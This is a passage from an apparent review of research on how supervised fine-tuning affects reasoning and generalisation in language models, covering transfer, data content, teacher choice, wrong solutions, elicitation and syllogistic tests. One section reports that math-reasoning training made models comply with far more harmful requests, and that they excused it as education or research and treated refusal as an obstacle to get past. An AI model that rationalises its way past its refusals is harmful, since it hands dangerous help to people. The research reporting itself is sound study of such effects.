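In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a study that found the opposite pattern, in which scores outside the training domain rose and then fell. They suggest that the results may differ because the test tasks did. The training schedule can also cause a late decline. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate and kept it constant for sixteen passes, accuracy on code peaked at 51.3% and ended at 30.9%, below the base model.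 With the gentler schedule, it ended at 58.0% after sixteen passes.

### Repetition and coverage

If SFT mainly makes a model memorise its examples, repeating the same few problems should hurt transfer. Ren and colleagues tested this with two runs of 640 steps and 32 examples per step. One run went through about 2,500 problems eight times, and the other went through about 20,000 problems once.

Repetition beat a single pass on almost all of the nine tests. It scored 61.7% against 48.0% on AIME24, 51.7% against 45.4% on code, and 59.9% against 46.8% on science. The single pass did better only at spotting false statements, with 75.2% against 72.6%. Variety still has value, because the full run, with 20,480 problems and eight passes, beat both on AIME24, code and science, though it also used eight times as many examples per step.

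The result is evidence against treating memorising and generalising as simple opposites. Seeing each solution eight times gave the model more opportunity to memorise it, but also more opportunity to learn whatever carried over to science and code.

### What the examples have to contain

To find out which part of the data mattered, Ren and colleagues trained the same models on four sets of about 20,000 examples. The first was the original mathematics set, and the second was that set without the thinking part. The third paired the same problems with short human-written solutions from the NuminaMath collection. The fourth required only arithmetic and consisted of Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can make 46 as 3 × 7 + 25. Qwen3-32B again wrote the solutions to these puzzles, which try and discard combinations and check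 the result.

| Training data, Qwen3-14B | MATH500 | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics, reasoning removed | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Mathematics, human solutions | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
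| Countdown with long reasoning | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Ren and colleagues elsewhere give the base model 44.1% on GPQA, which would make each gain in that column about two points smaller.

Removing the reasoning from the training data eliminates almost all of the gain on AIME24, even though the problems, answers and final solutions stay the same. The reasoning must therefore be responsible for the gain, but not necessarily because of its content. The model trained on long reasoning wrote about 16,900 tokens per AIME24 problem and the one trained without it wrote 3,500, so some of the gain may come from generating more tokens.

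Training on human solutions made the model worse on every test in the table, and its accuracy on code fell by almost half. Ren and colleagues blame the quality of these solutions, since many skip steps. But a Qwen model wrote the other three sets, presumably in a style closer to what another Qwen model would write. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning paraphrased by a language model worked better than human-written reasoning, even when the paraphrases contained errors. Unfamiliar wording could therefore explain part of the decline.

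The Countdown result is the most surprising. Training on these arithmetic puzzles nearly tripled the model's score on competition mathematics and raised its science score by 11 points. The model cannot have improved by learning keywords, theorem names or typical answers, because the puzzles contain none. Ren and colleagues conclude that it learned procedures, such as searching, backtracking and checking, that are useful in many subjects. The AIME24 score rose quickly, reaching 32.0% after half a pass through the puzzles. About 10,000 arithmetic puzzles cannot have taught the model the mathematics it needed for the competition problems, so it must have known much of it already.

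The same 14B model gained much less from reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems than from SFT. It was trained with GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same problem. With the same number of updates and batch size, the model reached 19.7% on AIME24, 44.0% on code and 51.2% on science. This does not show that SFT is the better method, because the SFT model learned from solutions by a larger model already trained to reason, while the GRPO model learned only from its own attempts. Ren and colleagues also did not match the total computation.

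### Weak models copy the form

The effect of the long mathematics solutions depends heavily on the model that receives them. Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 in exactly the same way:

| Weights | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | Tokens per MATH500 answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 5.7 → 5.0% | 9.1 → 7.0% | 14.3 → 9.4% | 16,800 |
| 4 billion | 11.0 → 30.7% | 20.6 → 24.4% | 14.6 → 37.9% | 7,600 |
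| 8 billion | 12.0 → 47.7% | 29.1 → 31.0% | 37.5 → 48.5% | 6,600 |
| 14 billion | 14.7 → 66.0% | 37.5 → 55.1% | 41.8 → 63.3% | 5,300 |

The smallest model learned to write very long answers but did not improve on any of these tests. It learned phrases used for checking answers without learning their purpose. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens.

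Ren and colleagues found further support for this by comparing the probabilities that the smallest and largest fine-tuned models assigned to each token in 11 long training solutions. The large model's advantage in prediction was greatest at words such as "therefore", "alternatively", "wait" and "check", and at the names of mathematical concepts. The small model predicted routine calculation reasonably well but was poor at predicting where a solution changes direction.

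Within this family, only the largest model shows a large gain outside mathematics that clearly depends on the reasoning, so the other gains in the table need careful interpretation. Guessing on GPQA would give 25%, and the two smallest base models score well below that, so they must often fail to give a usable answer. The 4B model rose to 37.9% after training on solutions with long reasoning, but it reached 38.2% after training on the solutions without it. On code, the 8B model scored 31.0% with long reasoning and 31.8% without.

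The choice of teacher matters as well as the student's size. When the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions instead of Qwen3-32B, the 8B model reached 42.1% on code and 55.0% on science. Some of the student's apparent weakness may come from a poor match with its teacher.

### A habit that spreads too far

Training on mathematics also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave the models 300 such requests and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate how far each answer complied. The 14B base model complied fully with 20.0% of the requests. The rate was 23.3% after training on the mathematics without reasoning and 53.7% after training on the same mathematics with long reasoning.

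The base model often gave only a short refusal. The model trained with long reasoning tended to mention the danger, suggest that the request might be for education or research, and then answer. A word-based detector found this kind of excuse in 6.3% of responses from the base model, 31.0% from the model trained without reasoning, and 67.3% from the model trained with it.

The model trained without reasoning was rated more helpful in general than the one trained with it, but its compliance with harmful requests hardly rose. A general improvement in answering questions therefore probably doesn't explain why compliance rose in the model trained with reasoning. Ren and colleagues suggest that long solutions teach a model to persist in looking for a way around each obstacle, and that it comes to treat refusal as another obstacle. Mathematics contains no rule in favour of answering dangerous questions,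 so what transferred looks more like a way of working than a principle of inference.

### Correct solutions that teach less

The 8B result with DeepSeek-R1 suggests that two sets of correct solutions can have very different effects. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*. They had a later version of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each attempt about 500,000 mathematics problems, and kept only solutions with the right final answer. They fine-tuned four base models on each teacher's solutions.

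All four models had higher average accuracy over five mathematics tests with gpt-oss: 54.6% against 49.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, 76.3% against 71.5% for Qwen2.5 32B, 62.7% against 57.4% for Qwen3 8B, and 50.5% against 29.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues trained two of the models for longer, but the gap remained. It also remained when they raised the limit on answer length from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens for every model except Qwen3 8B, which they did not test this way.

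The models fitted the less useful solutions better, with a training loss of 0.2 to 0.3 on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and about 0.6 on those of gpt-oss. Li and colleagues traced the difference to tokens that are almost certain from context, which make up a larger share of DeepSeek-R1's text. In both sets, the high losses fall on words that mark a turn in the reasoning, and the losses on these words are much closer between the two sets. A low average loss can therefore mean that the text is predictable, and is a poor measure of whether the model has learned to reason.

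Li and colleagues attribute the gap to branching. DeepSeek-R1 often starts on a new idea without following the last one through, while gpt-oss tends to pursue one line of deduction. When they deleted random steps from the gpt-oss solutions, models trained on the shortened solutions did much worse. Deleting steps from DeepSeek-R1's solutions did little harm and sometimes helped, which suggests that many of those steps were redundant.

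Li and colleagues made a better comparison by keeping the teacher the same. They removed the DeepSeek-R1 solutions that branched most and trained on the rest. Accuracy rose by up to 5.5 points on a single test and by 3.6 points on average across the five. Removing solutions also removes their problems, so the gain could partly come from a changed mix of problems. Still, an improvement from less data is hard to reconcile with the idea that any correct solution helps.

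This seems to conflict with the Countdown result, where backtracking appeared to be the useful part. Both findings can be true if the benefit comes from giving up an idea at the right moment. The recovering 14B model also backtracked less as it improved. But all five of Li and colleagues' tests are in mathematics, so they cover new problems in a familiar subject and do not show which solutions transfer best to other subjects.

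### Incorrect solutions that help

If SFT taught rules of inference, wrong solutions should make poor training data. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, found that they work remarkably well. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from a mathematics collection and from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. They sorted the solutions by whether the final answer matched the answer key and trained five base models on one kind or the other, with about 3,600 solutions of each kind for mathematics and 8,700 for MMLU. For Qwen2.5 14B, the average scores were:

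| Training solutions | Mathematics | General reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.3% | 53.2% | 52.9% |
| Mathematics, marked right | 68.2% | 65.9% | 63.9% |
| Mathematics, marked wrong | 63.8% | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| MMLU, marked right | 61.5% | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| MMLU, marked wrong | 60.5% | 71.0% | 64.4% |

Across the five models, training on mathematics solutions marked wrong led to scores about 12 points higher on general reasoning, and 4 points higher on planning and medicine, than training on solutions marked right. Tian and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions are more varied, because a problem can be got wrong in more ways than it can be solved, and that this variety makes them harder to fit and keeps the model from settling on a narrow template. Models trained on wrong solutions also predicted the next token with less certainty while reasoning,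 and wrote "maybe" and "wait" more often.

They tested the idea with a new training method that gives more weight to examples the model is slow to learn. If Δ is the drop in an example's loss since the previous pass, its weight is

$$w = \alpha\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(\beta\Delta)\bigr)$$

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α and β are constants. An example whose loss has hardly moved gets more weight than one whose loss has fallen sharply. On a mixture of right and wrong mathematics solutions, the method improved general reasoning in all five models, but only by 0.4 to 2.0 points. That is modest support for an explanation meant to account for a gap of 12.

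Many of the mathematics solutions labelled "wrong" may also be correct. Tian and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the errors, and it attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 (about 71%) to faults in the marking, where the answer key is incorrect or the program has misread a correct answer. The correct and wrong sets may also differ in the kind of problems they contain, because Tian and colleagues describe matching them in size but not problem by problem. For MMLU, the share of marking faults is about 23%, and the advantage of wrong solutions outside the training domain shrinks to between one and two points.

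The MMLU rows are more informative because most of their wrong solutions contain real mistakes. Training on them still raised the mathematics score from 39.3% to 60.5%, one point less than training on correct solutions. The validity of the solutions seems to have had little effect on what transferred.

One of the printed examples shows how this is possible. The problem is to find a car's average speed from a graph on which each square represents 20 miles. The solution misreads each square as 40 miles, which gives 320 miles in five hours and an answer of 64 miles per hour, twice the correct speed. The reasoning after the misreading is sound, so a model could learn from it how to calculate an average speed. The solution also includes several supposed checks of the distance, but each repeats the same misreading.

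### Rule, habit or existing ability

These experiments rule out the narrowest version of the view that SFT teaches only surface correlations, since no cue specific to mathematics problems could raise a model's science score by 20 points. But the experiments do not show that the model has learned a rule of inference, because none of the tests contains conflict items or compares a problem with a version whose logic has changed. The higher average could come from sounder reasoning steps, or from the same steps with more attempts to catch mistakes.

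A habit of checking explains more of the results. It would carry over from arithmetic puzzles to competition problems and from programming to mathematics, and a model could learn it from a solution with a wrong answer. The habit applies to any subject, but its value depends on which mistakes the model can recognise. In the earlier example about pets and coal, a model that chains words would chain them again when it reread its work, and confirm that some pets are lumps of coal. Looking for a counterexample would expose the mistake, provided the model already knew enough about pets and coal.

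The speed of the Countdown gain favours the idea that training released abilities the base model already had. The results for InternLM2.5, a model with 20 billion weights that was weaker at mathematics to begin with, also favour this idea. Ren and colleagues found that training on the same puzzles raised its MATH500 score only from 53.7% to 54.5%, while training on the long mathematics solutions raised it to 80.3%. They argue that search and checking are of little use to a model that lacks the knowledge to apply them to.

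Qwen3-14B scored 41.7% on AIME24 after training on the puzzles and 66.0% after training on the mathematics. The extra 24 points could come from new rules, mathematical facts, or search habits better suited to mathematics than to arithmetic games. The two data sets differ in all these respects and in length. Yu and colleagues describe the same problem in much of the field, where longer solutions usually also come with a different structure, a different teacher and more computation. To separate these explanations, researchers would need training sets that contain the same search habits but differ in whether the individual steps are valid, and test problems on which an invalid step leads to a different answer.

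## The view that fine-tuning selects abilities the model already has

Results like the quick gain in competition mathematics from training on Countdown puzzles motivate the third view, that fine-tuning works by elicitation. Its supporters think that a base model has already learned many ways of responding to a problem, some based on rules and some on cues, and that fine-tuning mostly changes which of them the model uses. If they are right, SFT teaches little of either rules or shortcuts, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two it teaches.

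### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made this view well known by proposing the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment, which turns a base model into a helpful assistant, teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and answers, most of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. On 300 new prompts, human judges rated its answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and generally preferred its answers to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

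*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* compares base models with their fine-tuned versions token by token. The two produce nearly the same tokens at most positions, and most of the differences concern style. But such counts can mislead because a few early tokens can determine the course of a whole answer.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) extends the hypothesis to reasoning. SFT on only 1,000 samples had brought a model to the level of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and the proposed explanation is that the samples taught the model to write out reasoning it could already do. The paper also argues that no amount of later training can elicit an ability that pretraining never supplied. This is true by definition, since eliciting an ability means bringing out one that is already there, but the hypothesis still needs evidence that later training only elicits abilities and does not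 add new ones.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that chat is a poor test of the hypothesis. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples in mathematics, code, multi-step questions and instruction following. Accuracy *P* kept rising with the number of examples *D*, roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. If *b* were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. No such law can hold forever, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but it fitted the range they tested.

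They also trained Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA-trained model scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the GSM8K-trained model 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o rated the LIMA-trained model's answers better in 84.4% of comparisons and the other model's better in 0.24%. The LIMA result rests on preference ratings, which can evidently be high for a model that writes in a pleasant style but gets the mathematics wrong. In a separate count of errors, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept declining up to the full training set of 7,500.

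This refutes the claim that a few examples are enough for any task. It is weaker evidence against the broader view, because a model may already have an ability but need more examples to use it reliably. One result from Raghavendra and colleagues supports this view. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on multi-step questions that contained no recent news, then asked it about 100 events from after its pretraining data ended. Correct answers to the direct questions rose from 8 to 32. The fine-tuning data could not have supplied those answers, so the model must have known or guessed them from what it had learned before.

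### Measuring how much fine-tuning adds

Part of the dispute is about what "knowledge" and "ability" mean. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces them with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score on a task:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}(P, \theta) \ge \delta\}$$

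Here θ is the model's weights, which don't count toward the program's length, and δ is the target score. The program may contain a prompt, some fine-tuning data or a small set of extra weights. If a short program is enough to reach the target, the model already held most of the information that the task requires. The base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. These lengths are upper limits, since nobody can compute the true minimum.

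The short programs show that adaptation needs little information, but they don't show that this information only selects an ability the model already has. The rule in the inference about herons fits easily into 545 bytes, so a program of that size could also teach a new rule. Post-training also did more than shorten the programs. The best GSM8K score reached with SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after post-training, although the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

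Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, reached a conclusion less favourable to this view. They defined superficial knowledge more narrowly, as only what a base model can gain from a change to its output layer. Such changes were enough to make models safer and less toxic, but a gap remained in school mathematics and factual questions. The gap shows that fine-tuning alters more than the last step of the computation, but not that it adds new abilities, since a model can also store existing abilities in its earlier layers.

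### The wrapper result

All of this work uses a model's scores to infer its abilities before fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, instead used small networks whose abilities they knew. They built some with Tracr, which converts a hand-written program into transformer weights, and trained others on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, a network learned in pretraining to count a given letter in a string, usually *a*. It was then fine-tuned only to count *b*s. Many of the fine-tuning strings contained a planted cue, exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a network that could count *a*s could get these right by adding one.

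Pretraining affected what the network learned from fine-tuning. When 0.1% of the counting questions in pretraining were about *b*, the fine-tuned network generally did well only on strings that contained the cue. When the share was 10% or 30%, it learned to count *b*s properly, even if 80% of the fine-tuning strings contained the cue. The networks pretrained with the 0.1% share learned a shortcut, as expected from the argument from the loss, but they built it from an ability they already had.

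Jain and colleagues then looked for the old ability inside the networks that used the shortcut. They trained a probe, a simple linear readout, on the activity after each layer, and it could still recover the number of *a*s. They also pruned the networks, deleting the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of *a*s and lowered accuracy on *b*. They call such a small, removable addition a wrapper.

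Finally, they retrained the fine-tuned networks on the old task, counting *a*s. Networks with enough *b* questions in their pretraining recovered the ability within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with only 0.1% *b* questions took about 3,000. A comparison network, pretrained to count *b*s, took 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*s, and learned only at the higher of two learning rates. The old ability still helped in every case, but it shortened retraining by only about a third in the networks that had learned the shortcut.

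Small models that write children's stories behaved similarly. After one kind of fine-tuning to discourage plot twists, 12% of a model's stories contained one. Thirty steps of training on stories with twists raised this to 56%. A control model whose pretraining data contained no twists also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after the same training.

The wrapper result depends on how the networks are fine-tuned. Even the networks with 0.1% learned to count *b*s when the learning rate was high enough and the cue sometimes failed. So fine-tuning can build an ability that the model barely had, at least when the ability is as simple as counting a letter.

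### A mixture of policies

Selection can also explain how training makes a model worse at something it can do. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, a paper with the earlier title *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, treat a model as a mixture of policies, or ways of responding:

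$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x)$$

Each policy π*ᵢ* has a weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose that the policies stay fixed and that RL can change only the weights, through one adjustable number η*ᵢ* per policy, with *wᵢ* proportional to *e* raised to the power η*ᵢ*. If policy *i* earns an average reward *rᵢ* on the training problems, then

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j w_j r_j$$

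The number η*ᵢ* rises for policies that earn more reward than the current average and falls for those that earn less. A policy's weight also depends on how fast the other numbers change, so a rarely used policy can earn more than the average and still lose weight temporarily. In the long run, only the policies with the highest reward keep any weight. The formula doesn't include what a policy does on other problems. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that when several policies tie for the highest reward and some other policy does worse, the tied policies that start with more weight increase their lead over the other tied policies. If a rule and a shortcut both earn the maximum reward in training, the outcome in this idealised case depends on which of them the model used more at the start.

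To create such a mixture, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on multiple-choice science questions labelled A or B. Half the example answers began with "I am Alice" and were correct if the label was A but refusals if it was B. The other half began with "I am Bob" and did the reverse. After SFT, the model used each name about half the time. They then ran RL on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Afterwards, the model called itself Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. RL on label B had the opposite effect.

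The model did not learn to answer every question, although that policy is simpler and would have earned just as much reward. The experiment shows that training can work by selection, but not that it usually does, and Barzdukas and colleagues describe their set-up as deliberately artificial. The SFT stage also taught the model two new conditional habits rather than selecting existing ones.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that the first two tokens of an ordinary base model's answer can work like Alice's name. When they made the base version of Olmo 3 7B begin its answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained with RL straight from the base model scored 75%. In their own RL runs, training raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65 and changed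 the model's later predictions comparatively little. The opening led to longer answers, but it also helped when all answers had the same length limit.

In the late stage of Olmo's base training, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces open with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a version of that data and trained the model again. With "Chicken" as the opening, the retrained model's accuracy was 37.2%, about equal to the 38.3% for "Okay". A model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4% with "Chicken".

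This is strong evidence that RL elicits abilities the model already has, but for SFT it mostly moves the question to an earlier stage of training. The opening triggers behavior that the model learned partly by predicting the next token in worked reasoning, as it would in SFT. If that kind of training taught only surface correlations, RL would be eliciting surface correlations.

### Experts near the pretrained weights

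Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, searched for existing abilities without any training at all. They added a small random number to every weight of a model and tested the result. If *s* is the score on a task, the share of random changes ε that improve it by at least *m* is

$$\rho(m) = \Pr_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\bigl[s(\theta + \varepsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\bigr]$$

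Gan and Isola set σ, the typical size of a change, to 0.001. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of changed models that did at least as well as the original on GSM8K was 0% at half a billion weights and 64% at 32 billion. On Countdown, the share rose from 8% to 60%. The changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, so they describe a large model as surrounded by a thicket of specialists.

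They turned this into a training method called RandOpt. In a typical run, it tries 5,000 random changes, tests each on 200 problems, keeps the best 50, and chooses each answer by a vote among the resulting models. With the same training computation, it matched or beat standard RL methods in most of their tests. The random changes carry no information about mathematics, and choosing 50 of the 5,000 adds only about 400 bits, so nearly everything the 50 models can do must come from the weights they started with.

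The accuracy gains overstate the improvement in reasoning. Voting helps by itself, and models trained by other methods also improved when their final answer was chosen by a vote among 50 answers. Much of the remaining gain came from fixing the answer format. RandOpt raised Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on GSM8K to 86.7%. Of that, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 from problems it had got wrong. The method gave small models small gains at best and did not work without pretraining. For large models the gains levelled off, and Gan and Isola leave open whether the method could produce dramatically new skills.

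### Does transfer follow the base model, and do failures reverse?

If fine-tuning mostly selects abilities the model already has, a fine-tuned model should transfer to new problems only as far as the base model's abilities allow. The other views do not require this limit. Two findings are consistent with it. Raghavendra and colleagues found that models that were better at a task before fine-tuning stayed ahead at every amount of data, and Ren and colleagues found that larger base models gained more from the same examples. But strong base models should also learn more under the conditional view, so neither finding distinguishes between the two views.

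The letter-counting experiment is better evidence for this view, because the network that learned the shortcut and the one that learned to count differed only in their pretraining mix. A result against the view is that fine-tuning the same Llama model on 1,000 LIMA examples and on 1,000 mathematics problems produced very different scores. Supporters can reply that the two sets elicited different abilities. That may be true, but then nobody can predict transfer from the base model alone.

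The view also implies that failures should be quick to reverse, since the model does not have to relearn an ability it has merely stopped using. The early dip that Ren and colleagues observed fits this well, because Qwen3-14B regained its accuracy on code within 20 further steps of training on mathematics alone. In other cases, the model may have lost the ability itself. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes fine-tuning that improves a model on the new task while suppressing its ability to write valid reasoning traces. Only a test of how fast the traces return would show whether the ability is still there.

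Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, studied recovery from much worse training by fine-tuning Olmo 2 1B on GSM8K solutions with realistic errors inserted. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Accuracy was 43.61% after SFT on correct solutions and averaged 13.80% when every solution was corrupted. RL then raised accuracy to about 60% in both cases, and the worst of 360 corrupted versions ended only 1.83 points below the uncorrupted one. RL without any SFT reached 35.00%, while SFT on eight short addition examples with wrong sums, followed by RL, reached 69.30%. Those eight examples could only have taught a format, so SFT evidently helped RL mostly by teaching the format.

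The recovery was complete, but it took 40,000 steps of RL that rewarded correct answers to thousands of problems. That is enough training to teach a small model some mathematics as well as to bring out abilities it already had. Misra and colleagues also found that eight additions with *correct* sums led to only 60.93%, a difference that is hard to explain except by chance.

For shortcuts, the relevant measure of speed is the number of conflict items a model needs before it switches to the rule. Warstadt and colleagues found that more pretraining generally reduced this number, which fits the selection view, but their finding covers only rules of grammar. A more direct test of whether SFT selects a rule or teaches it would be to make a similar count for multi-step deduction, comparing a base model that can sometimes solve the problems with one that never can.

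## Whether trained inference rules apply to unseen combinations and lengths

The most direct evidence on whether SFT teaches rules of deduction comes from artificial problems, because they let researchers control exactly which inferences a model is trained on. Researchers can keep the rule the same and change the premises, the names or the number of steps. Fine-tuned models usually do well on new premises and less well on new lengths. Problems shorter than any in training can be harder for them than longer ones.

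### Seven types of syllogism

Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, worked with syllogistic logic, which has four kinds of sentence: "all dogs are mammals", "no dogs are birds", "some pets are dogs" and "some pets are not dogs". Letters stand for the groups, each of which must have at least one member. "All" sentences can form chains of any length. For example, "all a are b", "all b are c" and "all c are d" together imply that all a are d. Every valid inference without superfluous premises belongs to one of seven types. In the table, a chain can replace any "all" premise.

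| Type | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All a are b; all c are d; some a are not d | Some b are not c |
| 2 | All a are x; all x are b | All a are b |
| 3 | All a are b; all c are d; all a are e; no d are e | Some b are not c |
| 4 | All a are b; all a are c | Some b are c |
| 5 | All a are b; all c are d; all e are f; some a are e; no d are f | Some b are not c |
| 6 | All a are b; all c are d; no b are d | No a are c |
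| 7 | All a are b; all c are d; some a are c | Some b are d |

An example of a type 1 inference is that if all pets are animals, all dogs are mammals and some pets are not mammals, then some animals are not dogs. The inference about herons is type 2, the simplest type, and all the other types contain chains like it.

In the premise selection task, the model receives about 40 premises and a conclusion that follows from some of them, and must write out exactly the premises the conclusion needs. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues built each list so that only one set of premises is right, and they used invented words so that the model could not rely on knowledge of the world. Forty premises have about a trillion possible subsets, so guessing the right one is practically impossible.

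### Failing the easier problems

They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and T5, a much smaller model from Google. The training problems came from 30 lists of premises and the test problems from other lists. They trained one version of each model on inferences of every length (the number of "all" premises), another without the five shortest lengths of each type of inference, and another without the five longest.

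| Test problems | Model | Lengths included in training | Lengths left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 76% |
| Shortest | T5 | 99% | 84% |
| Longest | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 82% |
| Longest | T5 | 79% | 80% |

GPT-4o-mini got about one in six long problems wrong whether or not it had trained on problems of that length, so its errors came from the length itself and not from the model's unfamiliarity with it. Leaving short problems out of training lowered its accuracy on them by 22 points, though the drop varied greatly between types. Accuracy fell from 91% to 20% on type 1 and from 99% to 71% on type 7, but stayed at 93% on type 5. Even on plain chains like the one about herons, accuracy fell from 100% to 89%.

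Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a model may have a rule even if it fails on longer problems. That allowance does not cover failures on shorter problems, which require the same operation fewer times and so should be easier for a model that had abstracted the operation from long examples. Testing on shorter problems also closely matches Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of inferring P from "P and Q". Vargas Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the models can extend a pattern but do not break it down into its component rules. They suggest that extending a chain needs only repeated pattern matching, though they did not test this explanation.

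Some of the answers marked wrong were valid proofs that included unneeded premises. Counting these as correct adds 9 points to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the unpractised short problems, and 26 points at the shortest length. That would bring it to about 85%, still 13 points below the version that had practised short problems. These proofs contained 5.4 unneeded premises on average. At the shortest length, adding that many premises makes an answer about as long as the shortest ones in training, so the model may have learned that answers are long. But it added about as many to problems just one step shorter than the training range, so it was not simply filling its answers up to a familiar length.

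Other errors are harder to reconcile with a rule. Among GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers whose fault was not only padding, 69% contained a premise that was not in the list. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the model confuses inference types whose conclusions have the same form. Types 1 and 3 both end in "some b are not c", and on some type 1 problems the model started a type 3 proof and then invented the "no d are e" premise that such a proof needs. It seems to have chosen a proof template based on the form of the conclusion, then added whatever premises were missing.

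They also trained the models to find a sentence for a proof by contradiction, one that follows if the conclusion is assumed to be false and whose opposite follows from the premises alone. The answer is always a single sentence, so a tendency to write long answers cannot interfere. GPT-4o-mini did better on this task. Leaving short problems out of training lowered its accuracy on them from 98% to 85%, and on type 1 only from 96% to 90%. T5's accuracy on type 1 still fell from 98% to 23%. Answer length therefore probably explains much of GPT-4o-mini's trouble with type 1, but a model can fail to apply an inference to shorter problems even when answer length never changes.

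### Practising with examples in the prompt

Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning*, used premise selection to compare ordinary SFT with meta-learning. Their version of meta-learning is still SFT, but with the data arranged differently. Each training prompt contains a list of premises *K*, three solved problems of the same inference type, and then a new problem. If *x* is a conclusion and *y* the premises it needs, the two losses for one example are

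$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid K, x)$$

$$L_{\text{meta}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid K, x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, x_3, y_3, x)$$

The solved examples usually don't contain the premises that the new problem needs, so finding the pattern the examples share lowers the loss more than copying their premises. In Lake and Baroni's meta-learning, words changed meaning from task to task, whereas here the seven inference types stay fixed and only the premises and names vary.

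Bertolazzi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, using either meta-learning or ordinary SFT. Both methods used the same problems and answers, but ordinary SFT went through them four times to make up for the extra examples in the meta-learning prompts. When training covered all lengths, the largest model reached 98.1% on new lists of premises with meta-learning and 95.8% with ordinary SFT. The smallest reached 93.1% and 85.6%, respectively.

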